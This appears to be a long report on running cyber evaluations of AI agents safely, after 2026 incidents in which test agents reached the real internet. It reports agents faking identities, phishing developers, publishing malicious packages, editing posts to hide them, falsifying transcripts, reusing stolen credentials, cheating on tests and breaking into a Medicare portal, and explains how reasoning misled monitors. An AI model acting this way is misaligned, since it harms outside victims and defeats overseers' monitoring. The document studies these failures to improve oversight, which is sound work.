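Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped expose the open connection in Irregular's environment sooner. Evaluators should test the connections as well as read the settings, because a setting can be wrong or do something other than its name suggests. At Larkfield Seeds, the evaluator should try to connect outwards from all three machines. A test from the desktop alone would miss an open connection on the print server, which the agent may control by the end of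 the run.

AISI ran the agent program OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside access except to language models, through internal relays, and told it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. AISI found that the agent had learned the organisation's name from domain names in the network configuration and security certificates. An agent in a sealed sandbox can therefore still learn who is testing it, which might change how it behaves.

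Anthropic wants its partners to use the model under test to check the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet stays disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

A short trial of this kind can easily miss a flaw. If the model escapes in one run out of a thousand, ten trial runs have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 5,000 evaluation runs have a 99% chance of at least one escape. Anthropic therefore advises partners to test at length before they begin the evaluation.

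The evaluator also has to confirm that the task is solvable and stays solvable during the run. One of Anthropic's agents looked elsewhere after its target shut down automatically mid-run, and another had made its own target unreachable. A range could check every few minutes that the target still responds and end the run if it doesn't.

The evaluator needs to check fictional names again before each run, as Irregular now accepts. It could also use web addresses ending in ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that nobody can register them. This would prevent a fictional address from matching a real one, but an agent with internet access that searched for "Larkfield Seeds" might still find a real merchant, and the odd address would make the range look less realistic.

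Finally, the prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, which would make the claim false. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, an explicit rule cut attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%, which suggests that such wording is among the easiest effective precautions. In Anthropic's experiments, however, a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, so repeating the scope at intervals during a long run may be worth trying.

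### What network logs and transcripts reveal

A network monitor records which machines connect to which addresses and how much data they send. The agent can't easily alter this log if it is stored outside the sandbox. On a sealed range, the monitor can raise an alarm at any outside connection, because any such connection means that something has gone wrong. On an open range, the log may show only that the agent exchanged encrypted data with GitHub, not whether it was downloading a tool or submitting malicious code.

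AISI's July alert shows this limit. AISI noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Mythos 5 had used Tor because of restrictions on GitHub. The fake identities and malicious code had not triggered an alert on their own, and without Tor the agent might have continued for longer. Evaluators also cannot assume that ordinary security products will help. In one exercise, agents looked for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's own systems, and a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

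A transcript monitor can recognise a fake identity because it reads the agent's commands, their results and often the agent's reasoning. The monitor is usually a language model whose instructions include the scope of the exercise. However, the agent produces much of what the monitor reads. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, and even records that have not been falsified can be misleading.

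Anthropic ran two existing monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents. One was auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. The other was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage.

| Transcript | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
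| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably too few to raise the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The offline monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. But with the research model, it was the reasoning that revealed its behavior. Evaluators would therefore benefit from running one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, and investigating any run that either one flags.

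Anthropic also reports that the live monitor it built after the incidents reliably detects all this behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one because the monitor's designers knew what they were looking for.

### Alarms that mean nothing

Monitoring a hacking test is harder than monitoring an office network, because the agent is supposed to attack things. According to Irregular, existing tools also flag most of the legitimate attacks in its simulations. There is too much data to read by hand, and real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

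At that rate, even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flags one permitted action in 10,000, and an evaluator makes 5,000 runs of 500 actions each within 72 hours, about 5% of the clean runs would set off an alarm. Staff would face about 240 false alarms, more than three an hour. At Irregular's upper limit, they should expect an average of 0.5 real incidents among those alarms.

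Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start to dismiss them. Sealing the network also helps here, because the monitor then only has to detect attempts to leave it, rather than determine whether an attack is part of the exercise.

### Stopping a run in time

Opus 4.7 found the real company at about its 1,816th action and began downloading all its users' email addresses at the 1,841st. Anthropic says the runs in its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If this run's 2,074 actions were evenly spaced, those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes. AISI's response took about an hour from alert to containment, which is quick by human standards but would have been too late to prevent the download from starting.

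Mythos 5 left far more time to intervene. It reached the real internet at about its 30th action and didn't publish its package until about the 1,400th, so an alarm at the first outside connection could have prevented the whole attack. This is a strong argument for stopping a run when an agent unexpectedly gets access, before anyone knows how the agent will use it.

Reviewing a test afterwards can't undo what an agent has done to a live system, though it can improve the next test. In response to the July incident, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, called for real-time oversight and warned that noticing a problem later isn't enough by itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

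Software therefore has to make the first decision. Anthropic's live monitor blocks a suspect action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode only blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so the agent may try again. When Anthropic resumed the Mythos 5 run from points where auto mode would have intervened, the model often tried similar actions again, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

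People still need the authority to stop a run when the software misses a problem. In June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a run that they saw no need to end. It is probably best to let anyone on duty stop a run without asking, and to require a senior person's approval to restart it. A needless stop wastes perhaps $100 or $200 in tokens, at the prices AISI has paid for long cyber-range runs. It also loses time, which is scarcer than money for a company like Irregular that has two or three days to finish its tests, so the developer should agree in advance to extend the deadline.

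The agent should also have a way to stop. One Claude model tried to quit an impossible task eight times and couldn't. At OpenAI, one agent considered reporting the attack and reasoned, "We can notify? No user," according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight*. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, has since set up an online address where agents can leave him messages. An agent on a properly sealed range couldn't reach it, so evaluators would have to build a reporting tool into the range.

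### From the alert to the clean-up

AISI staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. Once they found the malicious code on GitHub, they treated the matter as a security incident, halted every related evaluation and blocked staff from using the most capable models. Stopping every related run was sensible, because agents in other runs had found and used material that Mythos 5 left behind.

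The evaluator then isolates the machines without wiping them. At Larkfield Seeds, the range restores its machines after each run, which would destroy the evidence, so the evaluator has to switch off the automatic reset first. Evidence worth keeping includes the transcripts, network logs, copies of the machines, exact prompts and model version. OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of its agents, so the outside investigators could no longer test what it would have done under other conditions.

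Evaluators should also save copies of whatever the agent posted online before they take it down. Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, so the surviving versions may not be the ones its targets saw.

Then the evaluator lists and revokes every account, password and access key that the agent created. If one remains, another agent could use it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with a GitHub credential that a different agent had abandoned. Only the owner can revoke credentials that the agent stole, which is one reason to tell the owner quickly.

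Removing what an agent leaves on a platform usually takes the platform's help, as it did when AISI and GitHub cleaned up after the July runs. Even quick removal can come too late; PyPI took down Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

The last task is to search earlier runs. AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to search the 122 runs, and then past evaluations. Evaluators who have network records should use them to choose which runs to search. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that were later found to come from connected tests. CAISI recommends that evaluators look proactively for cheating by agents, and they could routinely search for out-of-scope actions at the same time, before any incident occurs.

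### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | What revealed it to the tester | Delay | How the activity ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | A general network alert | Up to three days | AISI stopped all runs within about an hour |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April 2026 | A review of old transcripts | Up to about three months | The runs ended without any intervention by the testers |
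| Anthropic, January 2026 | A further review of transcripts | About seven months | The agent reached its usage limit |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | 11 days after the agents first got past the internet controls | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

AISI was much faster than the others, although its monitoring wasn't built for the purpose. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

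This criticism seems fair for the period before July. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling can reveal a common fault in a test, but it is a poor way to find a rare attack. If Anthropic had sampled one run in a hundred at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs behind its first three incidents.

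OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. According to MINT Research, the company concluded that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The breach began on 11 July and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, so the alert would have come about nine days sooner.

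That finding was made in hindsight and doesn't establish that anyone would have acted. OpenAI would have had to treat this alarm more seriously than the one in June. Still, the monitors already existed, and a day would have been ample time to shut down an evaluation.

### Which changes are in place

All four organisations announced changes once the incidents had come to light. The table gives the latest status that each has reported.

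| Organisation | Change | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Internet access only with a specific justification | Adopted in August |
| AISI | Finer network controls on ranges, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable | Under way in August; AISI said on 1 October that it could resume most evaluations |
| Anthropic | Live monitor and stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests | In place by 31 August |
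| Anthropic | Rules for outside testers | In place by 31 August, when outside cyber tests had resumed |
| Anthropic | Offline monitor that biased reasoning misleads less easily | Planned in September, with an extra monitor running meanwhile |
| OpenAI | Review of how it handles outside testing | Announced on 4 August; no outcome reported |
| OpenAI | No live internet access in training its most advanced models | Announced in October |
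| Irregular | Shutdown of the affected evaluation and repair of the access fault | Done by August |
| Irregular | More human review, and an internal team to challenge its security assumptions | Under way |
| Irregular | Clearer records of each set-up, repeated name checks and a white paper on good practice | Planned |

Anthropic has reported completing the most work. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a similar live monitor to them. It adjusted the monitor so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them or Anthropic could update the monitor.

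OpenAI's review covers the right subjects for outside tests, including scope, requests for internet access, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Until OpenAI publishes the result, its partners' tests may be no better protected than before. Irregular's unfinished items also matter, because a misunderstanding about the set-up contributed to Anthropic's incidents.

Almost all these statuses are the organisations' own claims. The best public evidence of a change in practice is AISI's November test on Zero Energy, which it ran offline with separate monitoring. AISI still missed a misconfigured router before the test began. The range had no route to the internet, so the two most capable attackers AISI had tested only got further into the fictional company's network.

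## What an evaluation report should disclose

Outsiders learn about these tests mostly from the organisations that ran them. They can't inspect the range or question the agents, so they depend on the published report to judge how capable the model is and how its agents treated people outside the test. These judgements need different information, and a report can be thorough about one while including almost nothing about the other.

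### Facts behind a capability score

Suppose the evaluator at Larkfield Seeds announces that a new model completed the range in 80% of runs. Before a reader could compare this with another model's score, the evaluator would have to add:

- the exact model version, and whether it is the one on sale or an earlier checkpoint
- which safeguards were off
- the agent's tools and the program around the model
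- the token budget
- what the agent was meant to reach over the network, and what it could in fact reach
- the wording of the scope, ideally with the whole prompt
- how many runs the evaluator started, and how many it excluded and why
- the scoring rule, including how it treats success by forbidden means

AISI published much of this for Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security, AISI reported that the agents started with network access but no account on the company's Windows systems, that their goal was narrow, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. It also said it had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker, which a reader might otherwise assume the score covers.

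In the headline result, both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, but "completed" may leave out runs that ended early. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of 76% to 100%. If AISI had started 15 runs and the agent had given up in three of them, the fair figure would be 12 of 15, with an interval of 55% to 93%. If a server crash had ended those three runs, excluding them would be right. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report gives the reason for each exclusion.

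Two figures in the same report can also exclude different tasks. According to their published formulas, Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rate over all tasks, but left out tasks that nobody could assess when they calculated how often human and AI judges disagreed. With 80 passes, 10 fails and 10 unassessable tasks, the pass rate would be 80% over all tasks and 89% over the tasks that reviewers could judge. Because the formulas are public, a reader can convert one figure into the other.

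### Scoring success by forbidden means

The scoring rule for cheating can change a result more than any other item on the list. METR (2026) found this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent program. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

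| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can give different results depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task without cheating three times, cheats five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three of five) if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs. The task is longer than the agent's 50% time horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

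Each rule biases the result. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task properly but took a shortcut. Excluding runs with cheating is fair only if they would otherwise have gone like the rest. Agents probably cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, so excluding these runs tends to overrate the model. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives credit for tricks that may work only in a test, since a real software project has no hidden answer to extract. METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement.

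The choice can change a model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that a time horizon of 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A time horizon of more than 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Runs in which an agent goes outside the permitted scope are hard to interpret, because criminals have no such limits. An agent that gets into the records server by deceiving a real software supplier has shown a skill that a criminal could use, but one that reads the flag from the scoring software has shown much less about its ability to attack companies. It would therefore be best to report separate counts of runs completed within the scope, runs completed by going outside it, and runs that went outside it without completing the range.

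AISI's summary of the July incident doesn't give these counts. It describes the attacks on outsiders as unsuccessful, but a reader can't tell whether any of the ten affected runs still reached the flag or how AISI scored them.

### Facts about conduct

To judge how agents behaved, a reader needs to know:

- what kinds of unsanctioned action they took, and how serious each was
- how many runs were affected for each model, and out of how many
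- how the evaluator searched for such actions, and what the search could have missed
- who was affected and how, without the names of private individuals
- what the agent appeared to believe, and on what evidence
- the probable causes, including the evaluator's own mistakes
- which questions are still open

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two scales for severity. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness measures the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Mythos 5's attempt on the open-source project would rank high on deceptiveness and probably on overreach. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of an abandoned credential would rank lower on overreach, and the public accounts describe no attempt to hide it.

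The word "knowingly" makes overreach hard to score. Anthropic's research model broke into a company it apparently believed was simulated, so on a strict reading it hardly overreached. Evaluators could add a third scale for the effect on outsiders, which would not depend on what the agent believed.

Claims about what an agent believes need particular care because its reasoning, answers and actions can conflict. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 would agree that attacking its target was harmful and then attack anyway. A report that quoted only its answers would make the model look cautious.

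The report should also specify whether investigators read the agent's reasoning or only a summary of it. A smaller Anthropic model summarises Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that in the July runs, the smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue because the plan involved social engineering and account compromise. It then resumed. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the main model's reasoning was deceptive, but a refusal can also leave a gap in the record at the point investigators most need to examine.

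### Working out the July rates

Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or 8.2%. This figure averages over seven models, so it doesn't describe any particular agent. If AISI had made all 122 runs with Mythos 5, and the model had gone out of scope as often as it did in July, about 26 runs would have been affected.

Rates for separate models are more useful, although the small numbers of runs leave them uncertain.

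| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same true rate and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The zero for the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks because, if each had about nine runs, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 30% for any one model.

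An incident rate is better based on the number of runs that went wrong than on the number of out-of-scope actions, because one action can lead to others. Mythos 5 took 17 such actions in 43 runs, but the resulting 40% is not the chance that a run goes wrong. Once the agent had decided to attack the project, it needed an account, a change to submit, a second account to support the change, and messages to the maintainers, and each action made the next more likely. The number of actions does help to describe how extensive an attack was.

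Even the runs were not fully independent, because later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left on GitHub. One affected run could therefore make another more likely, which the Wilson formula doesn't allow for. Statisticians often handle such dependence by calculating an effective number of runs,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs in a group that can influence one another and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. If Mythos 5's runs came in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.2, its 43 runs would be worth about 18 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 11–35% to about 8–44%. The group size and correlation in this example are invented, since AISI's summary doesn't show which runs reused what. Readers could make a better estimate if AISI listed when each affected run started and whether it used material from another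 run.

A report should also disclose how long the runs were. According to The Record, the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, an average of over 1,700 per run. An agent whose run ends after 100 messages has much less time to give up on the intended route and look for another.

### Rates that count different things

Anthropic reported in July that it had found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but that doesn't make AISI's agents 1,900 times as dangerous. The published rates measure different things:

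| Rate | What it counts | Out of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, 8.2% | Runs with an unsanctioned action on the internet | Runs with open internet access in one evaluation |
| Anthropic, 0.004% | Runs that led to a break-in at a real organisation | Runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
| Irregular, under 0.01% | Incidents | Advanced simulations |
| Anthropic, 83% | Replays in which Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack | Replays from one point in a transcript |

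Anthropic's total may include many runs without a connection. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted fake accounts and failed attacks. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count of ten runs might fall to one or zero. The run most likely to count is the one Willison (2026) describes, in which the agent briefly had access to the sandbox where a suspicious outsider was testing its code.

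The rate for Anthropic would be more informative if it counted only Opus 4.7's attempts at the scenario whose target shared a real company's name. Four of those attempts led to a break-in, but Anthropic's July post doesn't give the total.

The 83% comes from Anthropic's October analysis of the AISI incident. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models tested under similar conditions began the attack in 0–13% of replays. These figures are useful for comparing models because each continued from the same situation, but they don't show how often a model would get into that situation.

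### What five organisations disclosed

The table compares the accounts AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI published in July and August 2026 with statements by Meta and Google that the press reported. OpenAI's column covers only the incident in Irregular's environment.

| Item | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Both named | Two named, one internal model | Not named | Not named | Gemini, no version |
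| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Classifiers and monitoring off | Reduced, no detail | Not given | Not given |
| What the prompt said about the internet | No limits on use | No access | No access | Not given | Not given |
| Runs searched | 122 | 141,006 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Runs affected | 10 | 6 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Who was affected | Project maintainers and other GitHub users | Three organisations | One website | One third party | Three companies |
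| Apparent belief | Mixed evidence | Described for each model | Took the site for part of the simulation | Not given | Took the sites for part of the test |
| Causes | Several, including its own choices | Set-up error and misunderstanding | Set-up error | Set-up error | Not given |
| Transcripts | Excerpts | One, lightly redacted | None | None | None |

Only AISI's account lets a reader calculate a rate for a particular model. Anthropic gives better evidence about conduct, because outsiders can check its description of Mythos 5 against the published transcript. OpenAI's post gives much less detail, although its later technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion shows that it can publish far more. Google claims that Gemini stopped by itself but gives no evidence that a reader could check.

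Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular as a testing partner. Each could have published how many runs it searched, but only Anthropic did. There is little reason to leave this number out, since publishing it would not identify a victim or describe an attack.

Irregular was in the best position to give a combined total of incidents across its clients. The Record reported that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected, and later noted that Irregular's published findings didn't specify how many incidents had occurred. Irregular wrote that it had timed those findings to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google's case became public only afterwards, and Irregular may not have known about it yet. If Irregular had published a dated total, readers could have seen whether Google's case was included.

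### A framework for explaining incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what developers should report and keep after an incident. It draws on aviation and other fields where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. The framework divides causes into three groups. System factors include training and the program around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers don't assume that these errors reflect a humanlike mind.

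The framework fits the July incident well. The faulty prompt and the open internet access were contextual factors. Mistaking a real project for part of the exercise was an error of understanding, and deceiving its maintainer was an error of decision-making. Any persistence the model learned in training would be a system factor. An evaluator who has to consider all three groups is less likely to blame only the test set-up or only the model.

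Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, the settings needed to repeat the run, and basic facts about each tool. Developers would keep more sensitive material for investigators, such as complete timestamped logs and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. That record would show whether an agent had created its own account, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub.

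The researchers also applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could list plausible causes from public information, but they needed logs, reasoning and system records to diagnose the problem more precisely. Readers of Meta's and Google's statements can likewise do little more than list plausible causes.

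Of the items in the two lists above, the framework covers causes, model versions, tools and prompts well. Because its purpose is to explain incidents that someone has already found, it doesn't cover how many runs had no incident, how anyone searched for incidents, how many people were affected, or capability scores. Its definition of an incident also requires harm. AISI found no real-world harm, so the July events might count only as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, although the researchers say the framework can be used for hazards too.

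Their advice on keeping records is especially relevant to testing. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer in some cases. Evaluation records may follow different rules, but an evaluator that deleted transcripts after 30 days could not have found an incident like Anthropic's from January 2026, which went undiscovered for about seven months. For high-risk cyber tests, keeping complete records for at least a year seems sensible.

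### Reasons to withhold information

The best reason to withhold information is to protect the people and organisations that agents attacked. A transcript can contain customers' data or reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed. Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others, saying it wanted to protect the affected organisations.

Redaction can hide names while letting readers follow who wrote what. In the diagram Willison reproduces, AISI replaced accounts and people with labels such as "PERSON_C". But labels give limited protection when the original exchange was public, because someone can search for an exact quotation and find its author. The project and the student who gave the warning became publicly known. Paraphrasing public posts would have made them harder to find, but would have removed some evidence.

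The case for withholding attack details depends on how new the attack is. Anthropic's models mostly exploited weak passwords and used other basic techniques, so a general description would help a criminal very little. Naming a company that still has the weak password would help much more. If an agent exploits a previously unknown flaw, the evaluator should keep the details private until the software's owner has had time to fix it.

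Evaluators also need to keep solutions to their tests out of training data. Even a description of the scoring can influence agents, as the ExploitGym paper did before the Hugging Face intrusion. These are good reasons to withhold a range's layout or the workings of its cheating detector, but evaluators can still publish the token budget, the number of runs and whether cheating counts as failure.

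Confidential access lets a reviewer check what the public can't see. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would get all the transcripts and could run the relevant models. Readers of such a review have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know the terms of the review. METR opens its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. But it says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

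In a later review, the evaluators had less freedom to publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

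Companies may refuse such deep access without some control over what reviewers publish. Reviewers should still insist on being able to say how many passages the company removed and their general subjects. If a report noted that the company cut two passages about its network, readers would know the account has gaps, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

Irregular suggests agreeing in advance on rules for sharing transcripts. This seems right, because after an incident the developer, the testing company and the victims may all have reasons to delay. Deciding beforehand who may read the transcripts and who removes personal data leaves less to negotiate while a victim waits for information.

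### Reporting a search that found nothing

Evaluators should also report searches that find no unsanctioned actions. If a developer discloses no incidents, readers can't tell whether its agents behaved well or nobody looked. A developer that searches thoroughly may then look worse than one that doesn't, which gives developers a reason to search less.

The strength of a finding of no incidents depends on how well the search detects them. If a search that misses nothing finds no incidents in $n$ independent runs, the true rate is probably below about $3/n$, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. If the search finds only a share $d$ of incidents, the limit rises to $3/(nd)$. For 5,000 runs, the limit is 0.06% with a perfect search and 0.3% with a search that finds one incident in five. An evaluator can estimate $d$ by hiding transcripts with known violations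 among the real ones and measuring what share of them the search finds.

The Record reports that AISI had begun scanning about 40,000 past samples for similar behaviour. If a perfect search found none, the upper limit on the rate would be about one in 13,000. That limit would apply only to this mix of tests, which may include many with weaker models or tighter network controls. To make the result comparable with the July rates, AISI would need to report a separate total for capable models with open internet access.

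If a search finds no incidents, the report should also state which records were searched. Anthropic's July post gave a total of 141,006 runs, but readers could not have known that this total did not include some connected tests.

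## Telling victims, partners and authorities

Before publishing a report, an evaluator whose agent has attacked an outsider should tell the victims so they can repair their systems, the developer and testing partners so they can find the cause, and the authorities so they can judge whether anyone is still in danger.

### What each audience needs

Suppose the agent at Larkfield Seeds has broken into the real seed merchant. The merchant needs to know which systems the agent entered and when, what it read, changed or left behind, and which passwords to replace. An explanation of why the agent did it can wait. Speed matters partly because the merchant may have legal deadlines. Under EU data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it.

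Platforms can sometimes reach people the evaluator can't. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with. Anthropic gave the PyPI team technical traces of the malicious package, which would help them look for related activity.

Developers and testing partners need the transcripts, exact prompts and network settings, but they should first get a warning to stop testing. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, confirmed the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. Other developers also tested models in Irregular's environments, and their agents could have reached the internet through the same fault in the meantime. A short warning to Irregular on 23 July would have been better, even if Anthropic's suspicion had turned out to be wrong.

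Authorities need an early judgement of how serious the incident is, whether it is still going on and who else might be exposed. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it found the attack, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. As a government body, AISI probably knew whom to call, but a private company may not know if the model it is testing reaches victims in several countries.

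### Who knew, and when

The table shows when each case happened and when people learned of it. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Agents acted | Tester found out | Victims told | Public told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | August |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
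| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI, Irregular's environment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 4 August |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 5 August |
| Google | May | Not reported | Not reported | September |

Anthropic began notifying victims three days after it identified the incidents, but at first it could reach only two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. About three months had passed since the earliest incidents, so nearly all of that delay came from slow detection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to tell the victim.

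Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, a US firm, argue that "who knew, and when" is the question most likely to matter after an incident. They find it troubling that the organisation that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event, which describes Anthropic's case well. They also write that the victims in both the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases failed to identify the activity themselves, but this is wrong about Hugging Face. Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and the lawyers note that it had already contacted the FBI.

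### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare breach, OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research medical spending, not to carry out a hacking exercise. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the model broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI says this happened while it was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) says it happened during training. Either way, it happened before release, and it shows that an evaluator may have to notify victims even when nobody thought of the test as a cyber test.

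Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

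The email contained much of what a victim needs. It explained in general terms how the model had got in, and said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The email also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

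OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for tips. An agency can reasonably take a few days to check whether a reported weakness exists, but if the sender's software has already exploited it, someone should start looking for damage the same day. OpenAI could have mentioned the intrusion in the subject line, phoned the agency and copied in the national cyber authority. Services Australia was also slow. It took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

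On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry why the company had delayed. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

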